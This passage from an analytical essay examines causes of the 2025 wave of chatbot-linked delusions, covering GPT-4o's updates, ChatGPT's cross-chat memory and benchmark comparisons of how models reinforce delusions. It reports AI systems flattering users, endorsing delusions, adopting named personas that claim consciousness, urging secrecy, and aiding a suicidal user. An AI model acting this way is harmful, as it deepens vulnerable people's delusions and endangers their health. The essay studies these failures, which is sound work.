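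Lopez's case against the April update is stronger than her case for the March one. OpenAI gave the March version to paying users first, and free users were due to receive it "over the next few weeks", according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025). If the new version caused a surge in the first days of April, the cases would have to come mainly from subscribers. Lopez doesn't report which plan her users had, and those on free accounts may still have been using the January version when their chatbot "awakened". ChatGPT also gained unusually many new users in late March, which would have produced more cases even if the model had stayed the same.

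One of her own cases does not fit either. A man whose case began at the start of April appears to have used only DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, so no update to GPT-4o can have been the direct cause. She calls the case atypical, and it is one of very few she found that did not involve ChatGPT. Still, it suggests something else was spreading at the same time, perhaps the prompts that users were copying from each other.

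Lopez blames the March update for the spiral personas, most of whose users did not become psychotic. In a footnote, she attributes the frequent overlap between the personas and psychosis to the launch of chat-history memory on 10 April. She does not claim that the March update caused a wave of psychosis.

The March emails also fit her theory poorly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". The 27 March version was available for only the last five days of the month, and at first only to subscribers, so at least some of the people who wrote had probably been using the version of 29 January. OpenAI's notes for the January version contain nothing about how readily the model agreed with people. A fault already present in January or February could have become worse on 27 March, which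 would fit both the "small trickle" Lopez saw early in the year and the surge that followed.

### What did OpenAI put back?

Whether the problem ended on 29 April depends on what the restored version was like. That was the March version, known internally as GG. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates almost certainly included it, because OpenAI had released only two in the previous twelve weeks. He also said that some parts of those updates were very good.

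OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem before the April launch, and the company acknowledged that it had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". On 18 April, a week before the update, a user on X called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met", in a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025). The post suggests that the sycophancy began before the update. But OpenAI tried its candidate models on a small number of people before launch, and this user could have been one of them, which might explain the word "suddenly".

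Press reports from the week of the withdrawal also blamed updates before the April release. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, attributed the flattery to a series of updates. eWeek wrote that the problem "seemed to stem from the March 27 update", but offered no evidence and may have confused the two releases. Nobody published sycophancy scores comparing the two versions at the time, and OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in its launch process. We can therefore infer from OpenAI's description of the restored version as "more balanced" only that it was less extreme than the April one.

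The restored model may have had better instructions than it did in early April, because OpenAI announced on 29 April that it was refining its system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. There are reasons to doubt that this would have been enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that once a company has trained a model to be sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the company can't simply switch it off with a prompt. OpenAI seems to have thought the same of the April version, since it changed the prompt on Sunday night and still replaced the whole model on Monday.

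The withdrawal removed the worst version, but no one had shown that the version it restored was safe for people with delusional ideas.

### One update or the GPT-4o line?

The April update came too late to have started the wave and was withdrawn too early to have sustained it, although it may have made some existing spirals worse and started a few others. The timing fits better with a fault in the GPT-4o line as it stood in spring 2025 than with a mistake in one training recipe that OpenAI noticed within days and corrected. That fault would have been present by March at the latest, survived the update's withdrawal and stayed in the default model until August.

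The second view also has to explain the fault's origin differently. OpenAI says it added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April update. If so, that reward explains why April was worse than March but not why March was already bad. A more general cause might be that OpenAI kept choosing the versions that users liked. As early as August 2024, it introduced a revision of GPT-4o by saying that users "tend to prefer" it. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023, argued during the April outcry that any company that shapes a chatbot's personality with A/B tests will end up with one that flatters users. VentureBeat reports that he saw the same thing happening in Microsoft's Copilot. On this view, each revision made GPT-4o a little more sycophantic, and in April the problem became too obvious to miss.

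The Reddit posts that Dai and colleagues studied offer some support for a slow build-up. The trend in posts about whether the AI was conscious changed at the end of July 2024, about eleven weeks after GPT-4o came out. But a more humanlike voice mode was released at the same time, and the method could date a change only to a major release. A slow build-up also doesn't explain why Lopez saw so little before January 2025 and so much in April. Something else must have happened that spring. The March update is one candidate, along with the memory feature, the arrival of new users and the habit of sharing prompts.

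OpenAI may have the data to separate the effect of the March update from other causes. It says its review normally includes small A/B tests, so before 27 March some users were probably trying the new version while others kept the January one. Both groups would have had the same memory features and seen the same news. If OpenAI still has those conversations, it could compare how often each version took up and elaborated on a user's delusional idea. Full spirals would be too rare to count in a small test, but single such replies should be common enough. Nobody at the company was making these comparisons in spring 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

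## Did memory across chats start the wave?

OpenAI launched memory across chats on 10 April 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o's March update and two weeks before its April one. Some of the people who went through crises that spring remember the date. In the Futurism article *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, Harrison Dupré suggests that the launch started the wave of delusion cases.

### How past conversations reach a new one

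A chatbot's model does not change when someone talks to it. Whatever it appears to remember about a user has to be in the text it receives before it writes a reply. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the software adds its stored notes about the user to the model's standing instructions. If *M* is those notes, *h* is the conversation so far and *q* is the user's latest message, the model works from

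*M* + *h* + *q*.

Opening a new chat empties *h*. Without memory, a chatbot that spent all week agreeing with an idea has no trace of it in the new chat. With memory on, *M* carries over. When OpenAI introduced saved memories, it warned that deleting a chat does not delete what ChatGPT saved from it.

The two kinds of memory fill *M* differently. ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation, and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip in July. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Chat-history memory added a background process that selects what to keep from past chats without a request from the user, so *M* could include things the user had mentioned only in passing. Users could read the list of saved memories, but OpenAI advised them to ask ChatGPT what else it remembered.

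Cross-chat memory could sustain a delusion. In the logs that Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's own earlier replies did more than its sycophancy to keep a delusion going. Within a single chat, those replies are in *h*. If a summary of them passes into *M*, the chatbot can stay consistent with them in the next chat, and a persona with a name and a history can return. This is an inference from how the feature works, and users had other ways to bring a persona back. One participant whose logs Moore and colleagues analysed asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into several conversations.

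With memory, ChatGPT can also bring up private matters the user has not mentioned that day. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told ChatGPT about his divorce while planning a summer trip. In a Wall Street Journal interview, retold by Harrison Dupré, he said that for months afterwards it steered unrelated conversations back to his marriage. He found this irritating. Someone who already suspects that the chatbot is conscious, or that it has a message for them, could take the same behaviour as proof.

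### The people who blame the April launch

Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half when its replies changed in April 2025. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that her spiral began when she asked it how long they had been working on stories together. It answered a year and a half, but said it thought they had been "building worlds" for "much longer". Small believed in past lives and wanted to know more. ChatGPT told her that she was at least 12,000 years old, that she had once been an Egyptian priestess, and that she would soon meet her soulmate, a writer called Aven. She waited for Aven on a beach that month and in a bookshop about a month later.

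The true part of ChatGPT's first answer may have made the rest easier to believe. Chat-history memory could have supplied that part, but so could a saved memory or an earlier remark in the same chat. Small says that "a huge amount of us" began to spiral because of the memory change. By "us" she means herself and people she has met who had similar experiences. If she is right about her own case, she began to spiral and went to the beach within twenty days of the launch. That is quick, but Allan Brooks's whole episode lasted only three weeks.

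Harrison Dupré spoke to a man whose wife, now his ex-wife, believes that she discovered spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. The man had called another husband in the same position and mentioned the date of the memory launch, and the other husband replied that it "aligns perfectly". But the second husband was agreeing to a date he had just heard, and anyone who remembers the trouble starting "around the middle of April" could match it to either model update almost as well.

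Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher in Ohio, was obsessed with ChatGPT for about six months. He grew up in an abusive religious community and had told ChatGPT about it. He is no longer religious, but he says the chatbot took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth. He told Harrison Dupré that he felt manipulated and had no logical explanation for it "other than the long-term memory". According to CBS News, the obsession started when he asked for parenting advice and ended up talking about his childhood for hours, so at that stage, at least, ChatGPT had the details from the conversation itself.

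Small, Nicholls and Brooks all belong to the Human Line Project, and Small and Nicholls moderate its online groups. They have been comparing their stories for a year, so their accounts are not independent evidence of when the change happened. They can better describe what it felt like, and several told Harrison Dupré that ChatGPT suddenly seemed like a close friend who really knew them. OpenAI had intended something like this. In his announcement, Altman looked forward to "AI systems that get to know you over your life".

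Lawyers have also made this argument. Austin Gordon, who lived in Colorado, took his own life at the age of 40. His family alleges that GPT-4o's expanded memory stored information about users and brought it up across conversations "in order to create deeper intimacy". In his last conversation, ChatGPT referred to what he had told it earlier about his childhood while it helped him write what the suit calls a "suicide lullaby". This is good evidence that ChatGPT used memory in that conversation. It is weaker evidence about the wave of delusions, because Gordon's is a suicide case and the complaint also blames sycophancy and the chatbot's humanlike manner, and does not have to separate their effects from those of memory.

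On 2 May 2025, OpenAI said that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase. This offers little reassurance, because OpenAI had not been testing new versions for sycophancy and so was unlikely to detect a broad effect.

### Does memory make chatbots more sycophantic?

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot for their usual questions for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint at this. Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's real conversations, and with a short memory profile that software had distilled from those conversations.

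| Model | Sycophantic replies with no background | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

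In three of the models, the profile had far more effect than the conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suspect this was partly because the prompt told the model to personalise its answer. The effect would still matter in practice, since a company that builds a memory feature also has to tell the model what to do with the memories.

The effect was smaller in a Meta study with invented users and more models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a chatbot into agreeing with a particular fictional person when it should not. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile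 of somebody else made little difference.

The user's attitude mattered more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those in which the user seemed open to it. A person who is sure of a delusion probably sounds closed to disagreement whether memory is on or off.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial memory systems that developers can attach to a model. They generated short conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, had each system extract memories from them, and then asked the model a question to which the misconception suggested a wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to that wrong answer. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when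 given the whole earlier conversation. When given only the extracted memories, it switched 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% of the time, depending on the system. On questions about science and medicine, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%.

Bensal and colleagues trace the problem to the systems' tendency to store the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, one of the systems, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. If ChatGPT's memory worked in a similar way, a sensible objection from the chatbot would have been lost between chats unless the user had accepted it, which people in a delusional spiral seldom do.

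Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models stored memories and an objective question, and found a median failure rate of 97% on the 200 items about sycophancy. They had used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. The result therefore shows that such failures are easy to provoke in nearly any model, but not how often ordinary users encounter them.

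None of these experiments used ChatGPT's own memory, which OpenAI does not offer to outside developers, and none measured delusions. Together they still make it likely that memory increased sycophancy in at least some models. But they also make it harder to blame the April launch, because a short digest of facts about the user had the largest effect, and ChatGPT had kept one since 2024 in the form of saved memories. If a digest were enough, spirals should have become common that year, but Lopez found almost none before January 2025. Perhaps the fuller digest of April 2025 had a much stronger effect, or perhaps memory did serious harm only in combination with the more flattering GPT-4o of that spring.

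### Who had the feature, and when?

Memory across chats launched too late to explain the puzzling emails of March or the surge that Lopez saw at the start of April. According to CBS News, Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, a support group, in April 2025 after watching a relative go through a delusional episode. That episode therefore began before the launch or within three weeks after it. Memory could have made the wave larger without starting it, which is roughly what Lopez believes.

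Google's Gemini could draw on past conversations before ChatGPT could, starting in mid-February 2025, as The Decoder noted when ChatGPT added the feature. Journalists have linked some mental health crises to Gemini, but nobody has described a wave of them in February and March. This is only weak evidence that memory alone was not enough, because Gemini had a different audience and a different model.

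ChatGPT's free users are a better comparison. Until 3 June they had only saved memories, a limit OpenAI stated in its 8 May release notes. If a free user's spiral began in April or May, chat-history memory played no part in it. The published accounts rarely mention which plan the user had, but families could check bank statements for a subscription.

Comparing subscribers in different regions would be better still. For the 28 days from 10 April to 7 May, subscribers outside Europe had chat-history memory and European subscribers did not, while both groups got the same versions of GPT-4o at the same time. As an invented example, if the number of spirals that began among subscribers outside Europe rose from 10 in the four weeks before the launch to 30 in the four weeks after it, while the number in Europe rose from 4 to 6, cases would have tripled with memory and risen by half without it. That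 would mean memory had doubled the risk (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2), and the 25 April update could not explain the difference because it affected both groups. Chance could easily produce such a result with numbers this small, so the comparison would need many more cases than anyone has dated so far.

Memory also matters less the longer a single chat goes on, because *h* grows until it is much larger than *M*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar effect when they put a long conversation by the same fictional person between the profile and the test message. The profile's own contribution fell from 6.97 points to 1.82. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS News that many of the bad outcomes followed prolonged use, with thousands of messages, and that the safeguards may break down in conversations of that length. Jain and colleagues describe one well-known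 case, evidently Brooks's, as a "300-hour conversation". If it was literally one conversation, the chat already contained everything ChatGPT needed to keep his theory going, up to the limit of what the model could take in at once.

Other spirals continued across chats. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had about 250 conversations each, with an average of 82 messages per conversation. These totals include ordinary use, and a few very long chats may have raised the average, but people who opened that many chats had many chances to start fresh. The memory feature could have carried the delusion from one chat to the next, but so could a pasted message or the user's own memory of the last conversation.

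### The Danish student and the tariffs

One European case can be dated closely enough to test. In 2025 a Danish student in his twenties was finishing his master's thesis when he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Neither he nor his relatives had a record of mental illness. "It felt as though it knew me," he said later. Over the next four weeks or so, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market, and that his predictions would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed that April. ChatGPT encouraged him and urged him to keep his ideas from people who did not understand. He wandered the grounds of the Danish parliament for two days until the security service asked him to leave, and he wrote to several politicians. His family took him to hospital, where he kept talking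 to ChatGPT. His doctors eventually diagnosed a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Seven months after he left hospital, he was well and had a full-time job.

Denmark is in the European Union, so he could not have had chat-history memory before 8 May, and after that only if he subscribed and switched it on. His doctors do not give the date of his admission, but other details narrow it down. About six months after his discharge, and still in 2025, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist, so he must have left hospital by about the end of June, after a five-day stay. He had uploaded the diary three months before his admission, by about the end of March, and his family had noticed a marked change in him eight weeks before admission, by about the end of April. Even if "about six months" is wrong by a few weeks, the conversations that led to his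 illness began before the feature reached Denmark.

He may have had saved memories, and he might have switched on the newer chat-history memory towards the end. But the feeling that the chatbot knew him, which the American users attribute to the April launch, came from 200 pages that he had put into the conversation himself, which supplied *h* in the formula. Chat-history memory would have given many more people that experience without the effort, which is a reason to think it could raise the number of cases, though it was clearly not necessary for a severe one.

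### Did the 2026 upgrade bring new cases?

OpenAI has since expanded ChatGPT's memory again, on a larger scale. On 5 May 2026 it improved ChatGPT's ability to draw on past chats for subscribers, and on 4 June it began replacing the old memory system with one that updates itself. Subscribers in the United States got the new system first, along with twice the memory capacity. Other countries and free users were to follow over the next few weeks. The change was bigger for free users, because OpenAI says it could not previously offer them a version of the background process that met its standards.

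If memory were enough to cause a wave, new cases should have risen from June 2026 among American subscribers, then a few weeks later among everyone else. The sources that date the 2025 cases don't cover this period. The Human Line survey closed in February 2026, and researchers finished collecting the Stanford chat logs before the upgrade. There is also a long delay between onset and report, so cases that began that summer may not come to light until 2027.

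If few new delusion cases appeared over the summer, memory could still have contributed to the 2025 cases. By that summer, ChatGPT no longer offered GPT-4o, and its default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made no significant difference to the sycophancy of GPT-5.1, an earlier model in the same series, so memory may have been dangerous with GPT-4o and fairly harmless with its successors. A surge in new cases would be more informative, because it would have happened without GPT-4o.

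OpenAI's announcement says the new system was tested against three goals: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences, and staying current. It reports no test for sycophancy. A memory that met all three goals perfectly could still help sustain a delusion by recalling the user's mission, following their preference not to hear doubts about it, and keeping track of its progress.

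OpenAI could settle much of this from its own records. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so it has a way of detecting them. It also knows each account's plan, region and memory settings. It could compare the rate of these signs in accounts that received the upgrade in early June with the rate in accounts that were still waiting, which would show whether memory raises the risk with current models. If it still has the conversations from April and May 2025, the same comparison for those months would show whether memory raised the risk with GPT-4o.

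## Does GPT-4o reinforce delusions more than other models in controlled tests?

In a real case, it is hard to separate the model's influence from the user's circumstances, the number of people using ChatGPT and what relatives had read in the news. Controlled tests remove most of these complications. Researchers send the same messages to several models and compare the replies, so any consistent difference comes from the models or the software around them. In the formula for known cases, *N* × *r* × *p*, these tests help estimate only the part of *r*, the risk per user, that depends on what the chatbot writes.

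If GPT-4o reinforced delusions more than later models, replacing it could have reduced the risk. If it also reinforced them more than other chatbots available in spring 2025, that would help explain why most of the known cases involve ChatGPT.

### GPT-4o and its successors

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit led from Princeton University, is the most direct comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5. Each conversation started with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, signs of mania, home-made theories or AI consciousness, and ran for 20 turns. Kimi K2, another language model, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but would not start it. The team held all 14 conversations with each model, both in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API, for a total of 56. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied the messages across by hand.

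Two assistants graded every reply, giving one to three points each time the reply showed one of eight behaviours. A reply could be scored more than once for the same behaviour. The table shows the average number of points per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, programming interface | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, programming interface | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
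| Raising the emotional stakes | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In ChatGPT, GPT-4o reinforced delusions more than three times as much as GPT-5 did. The two graders often disagreed about individual replies (the correlation between their scores was 0.41), but the main results were the same using either grader's scores.

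GPT-4o did far worse through the programming interface than in ChatGPT, although OpenAI describes the two as the same model. ChatGPT adds its own instructions and safety filters. OpenAI had also announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a slower reasoning model. If it was already doing so when the team ran its tests in early October 2025, some of the "GPT-4o" replies in ChatGPT may have come from a safer model. Users in the spring had no such protection, so their conversations may have been closer to the programming-interface results. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o suggested help quite often at first, most often at the fourth turn, and then less and less. After the fifteenth turn, it reinforced delusions about as much in ChatGPT as through the programming interface.

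The GPT-5 in this audit may differ from the version that replaced GPT-4o in August. An earlier test used the same opening messages in mid-August, through the API. In that test, ChatGPT's version of GPT-5 scored about ten times as many points for harmful behaviour as for protective. By early October, it scored more for protective behaviour than for harmful. The reason could be that OpenAI revised GPT-5 Instant on 3 October to recognise distress better, but the audit does not give the exact day of each conversation. GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two tests.

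A psychiatric study from the same summer found a much smaller difference between the two models. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages that someone with psychosis might send, covering delusional ideas, suspicion, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised speech. They paired each one with a harmless message of similar length and structure. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent every message once, each in a new session, to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated the 474 replies from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate).

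| Version | Model | Odds of a worse rating for psychotic messages, relative to harmless ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, the former default for subscribers | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
| GPT-5 Auto | GPT-5, the default for subscribers | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |
| "Free" | Uncertain | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |

Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, calls the free version a GPT-5 product in an interview for *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026). But the study's dataset (2025) describes it as the version anyone could use without a subscription or an account. According to OpenAI's release notes, people who were not signed in did not get GPT-5 Instant until 22 October. If the researchers tested the free version without signing in, it was probably running an older model, so the study's worst result may not have come from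 GPT-5.

Jutla also told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were statistically the same. The study found no reliable difference, but it was too small to rule out a large one. GPT-4o's odds ratio is about 1.6 times GPT-5's, and a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the range for that multiple at about 0.5 to 5. The rating also covers more than reinforcement. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) lists four parts of a good response: recognising psychosis, not reinforcing it, acknowledging the urgency and offering resources. A reply that didn't reinforce the delusion could still get a worse rating if it didn't say where to get help.

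The two studies are easier to reconcile if the difference between the models appears only later in a conversation. In the audit, GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved similarly in the first few turns in ChatGPT but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation, a difference that a study of single messages would not detect.

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of a long conversation. In September 2025, one of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT. By the end, the chatbot had adopted the name Anima, claimed that its consciousness was growing and was helping Lee to record evidence that reality was a computer simulation. The team then gave five models none of this conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, as if each model had written the chatbot's side itself.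 They followed this with a test message from Lee, such as a proposal to stop his medication or cut off his family. Each model answered 12 test messages at all three levels and four more after the full conversation, for a total of 200 replies. Human coders who did not know which model had written each reply scored 195 of them on scales from 0 to 3.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
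| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after all 116. At first its responses denied that it had emotions or consciousness, but after the full conversation they described it as "an emergent mind". Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safer responses after the same conversation because they treated it as a reason for concern. Grok 4.1 Fast's risk score was high from the first message.

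GPT-4o was clearly worse than the two safest models but no worse than Grok or Gemini, both released eighteen months after it. GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT followed Lee into the delusion, so the study doesn't show that GPT-5 was safe from the start. The researcher steered the conversation toward the delusion on purpose, but a person with a strong belief may steer just as hard without meaning to.

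GPT-4o also did this with fairly little flattery. It scored 1.00 for praising the user and 2.13 for accepting the delusion as true, and it was the least warm of the five models. A chatbot that takes every claim at face value can support a delusion just as effectively as one that flatters the user. When Lee said someone else had put thoughts into his head, a classic symptom of schizophrenia, GPT-4o called this a "fascinating development".

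### Which GPT-4o did they test?

Nicholls and colleagues used the original GPT-4o from May 2024, which they note is not the version OpenAI withdrew. *DelusionEval*, the benchmark that Moore and colleagues built from the Stanford chat logs, used a version from November 2024. Nobody seems to have run a delusion test on the April 2025 update during the few days it was available.

| Test | Version of GPT-4o | Date of test |
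|---|---|---|
| Nicholls and colleagues | May 2024 | 16 December 2025 |
| *DelusionEval* (Moore and colleagues) | November 2024 | 2026 |
| Shen and colleagues | The one in ChatGPT, probably the 27 March update | 28–29 August 2025 |
| *LLM Spirals of Delusion* | The one in ChatGPT, probably the 27 March update | Early October 2025 |

The last two rows depend on OpenAI's update log being complete. If it is, ChatGPT was still using the March version of GPT-4o in August and October, which fits the stable scores between those months. So the audit probably tested the model most people were using in the spring and summer of 2025, though with different safeguards around it.

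*DelusionEval* comes closest to comparing a 2024 version with what the affected users saw. Moore and colleagues divided the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals into stretches of up to 20 messages. They kept 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. After each user message, they had the model under test write the next reply. They left that reply out of the later history, so every model faced the same conversation. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the behaviour was present.

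The chatbots in the original logs showed the delusional behaviours in 86.2% of their replies. GPT-4o of November 2024, given the same histories, did so in 50.3%. OpenAI's updates in 2025 may not account for the difference, because Moore and colleagues had selected these stretches for their bad replies. Even the same model would probably have done better on average if asked to write the replies again. The original chatbots may also have had memory and different instructions, and for about a quarter of the selected material nobody knows which model wrote the replies.

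A fairer comparison would give the same histories to the November and March versions, but outside researchers can no longer do this because OpenAI has stopped offering the March version. None of these studies compared two versions of GPT-4o while the March version was available, so we can't tell from them whether the 27 March update made the model more likely to reinforce delusions.

The tests show that the tendency existed before 2025. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o also showed delusional behaviours more often than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, which showed them in 32.3% of replies. This supports the idea that the whole GPT-4o line had a problem, but it doesn't explain the timing of reported delusions. Nicholls and colleagues note that these reports remained infrequent until a year after GPT-4o's release. They suggest that later updates may have amplified an existing weakness, but allow that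 the surge may reflect increased attention.

### Did GPT-4o stand out in spring 2025?

Most of the models that did better than GPT-4o in these tests did not exist when the wave of delusion cases began. Someone who wanted a different chatbot in April or May 2025 could have chosen Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 or one of several Claude models.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) included many of these. The researchers wrote 30 daily messages from a fictional man who was stressed, isolated and sleeping badly. He first describes mildly odd experiences, then grows suspicious of technology, including the chatbot, and finally expresses psychotic ideas. The researchers sent the same script to 15 models in November and December 2025. Four psychology students rated each reply on a scale from taking the man's claims at face value to treating them as possible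 signs of illness.

Eight of the 15 models were available, at least as previews, by the end of May 2025:

| Model | First day on which its replies raised possible illness |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never |

Three weeks is a long time, but no model in this group suggested any sooner that the man might be ill. The four at the bottom never did, though they offered him more emotional support as he got worse. The Claude 4.5 models, released that autumn, raised the possibility within six days. Each model had only one conversation, so a gap of two days means little. GPT-4o was also slow to suggest that the man take a break from the chatbot, doing so once, on day 28. GPT-5.1 raised possible illness earlier, on day 7 or 14 depending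 on the version, but never suggested a break.

Gemini also did worse than GPT-4o in two other tests. In *DelusionEval*, delusional behaviours appeared in 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies, compared with 50.3% of GPT-4o's and about 49% of those from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing models from different companies because the release dates differ. That matters less here because all three models were available in spring 2025. But the comparison may still be biased, because GPT-4o had written much of the chatbot's side of these conversations and the other models had to continue in its voice.

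*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) scored how far models confirmed simulated delusions, from 0 (bringing the user back to reality) to 2 (amplifying the delusion). Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst average score, 1.34. GPT-4o averaged 1.08, GPT-5 0.42 and Claude Sonnet 0.26, the best result.

These three tests may understate the problem with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* used a 2024 version, and the other two name the model only as GPT-4o, which developers would usually take to mean a 2024 version. Spiral-Bench, a test that the AI researcher Sam Paech published in August 2025, is more useful because it included the version from ChatGPT. The Princeton audit borrowed its method, but Spiral-Bench uses 30 conversations and GPT-5 as the only judge. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports safety scores of 87 out of 100 for GPT-5 and 22.4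 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from late May. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below ChatGPT's GPT-4o, so the version people were using in the summer of 2025 was not the worst model available.

A model can resist one kind of user and give in to another, so its ranking can depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly in Spiral-Bench and in the 30-day script, while a Claude Sonnet model came first in *The Psychogenic Machine*. Tim Hua noted in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4 did quite well in his own simulated conversations despite its poor result in Spiral-Bench. GPT-4o's results were more consistent. It did poorly in all of these tests, but in each of them at least one model from the same spring did worse.

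If Gemini and DeepSeek were at least as likely as GPT-4o to go along with a delusion, their users should have been at risk too. That makes it harder to explain by GPT-4o's replies alone why the cases were concentrated in ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have produced more known cases because it had more users, because of its memory feature, or because people used it differently.

The tests also don't show whether GPT-4o was more likely to introduce strange ideas itself, because the user brings one up at or near the start of each. Lopez claimed in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* that GPT-4o was almost alone in producing a mystical persona without the user asking for one. To test that, researchers would have to hold long, ordinary conversations about recipes, spreadsheets or marriage and count how often each model turned them towards something mystical. They can still do this with the 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

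### How agreement alone can produce a spiral

The tests measure chatbots' replies, not their effect on the person reading them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a chatbot that merely agrees with a perfectly rational user could make her nearly certain of something false. The imaginary user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

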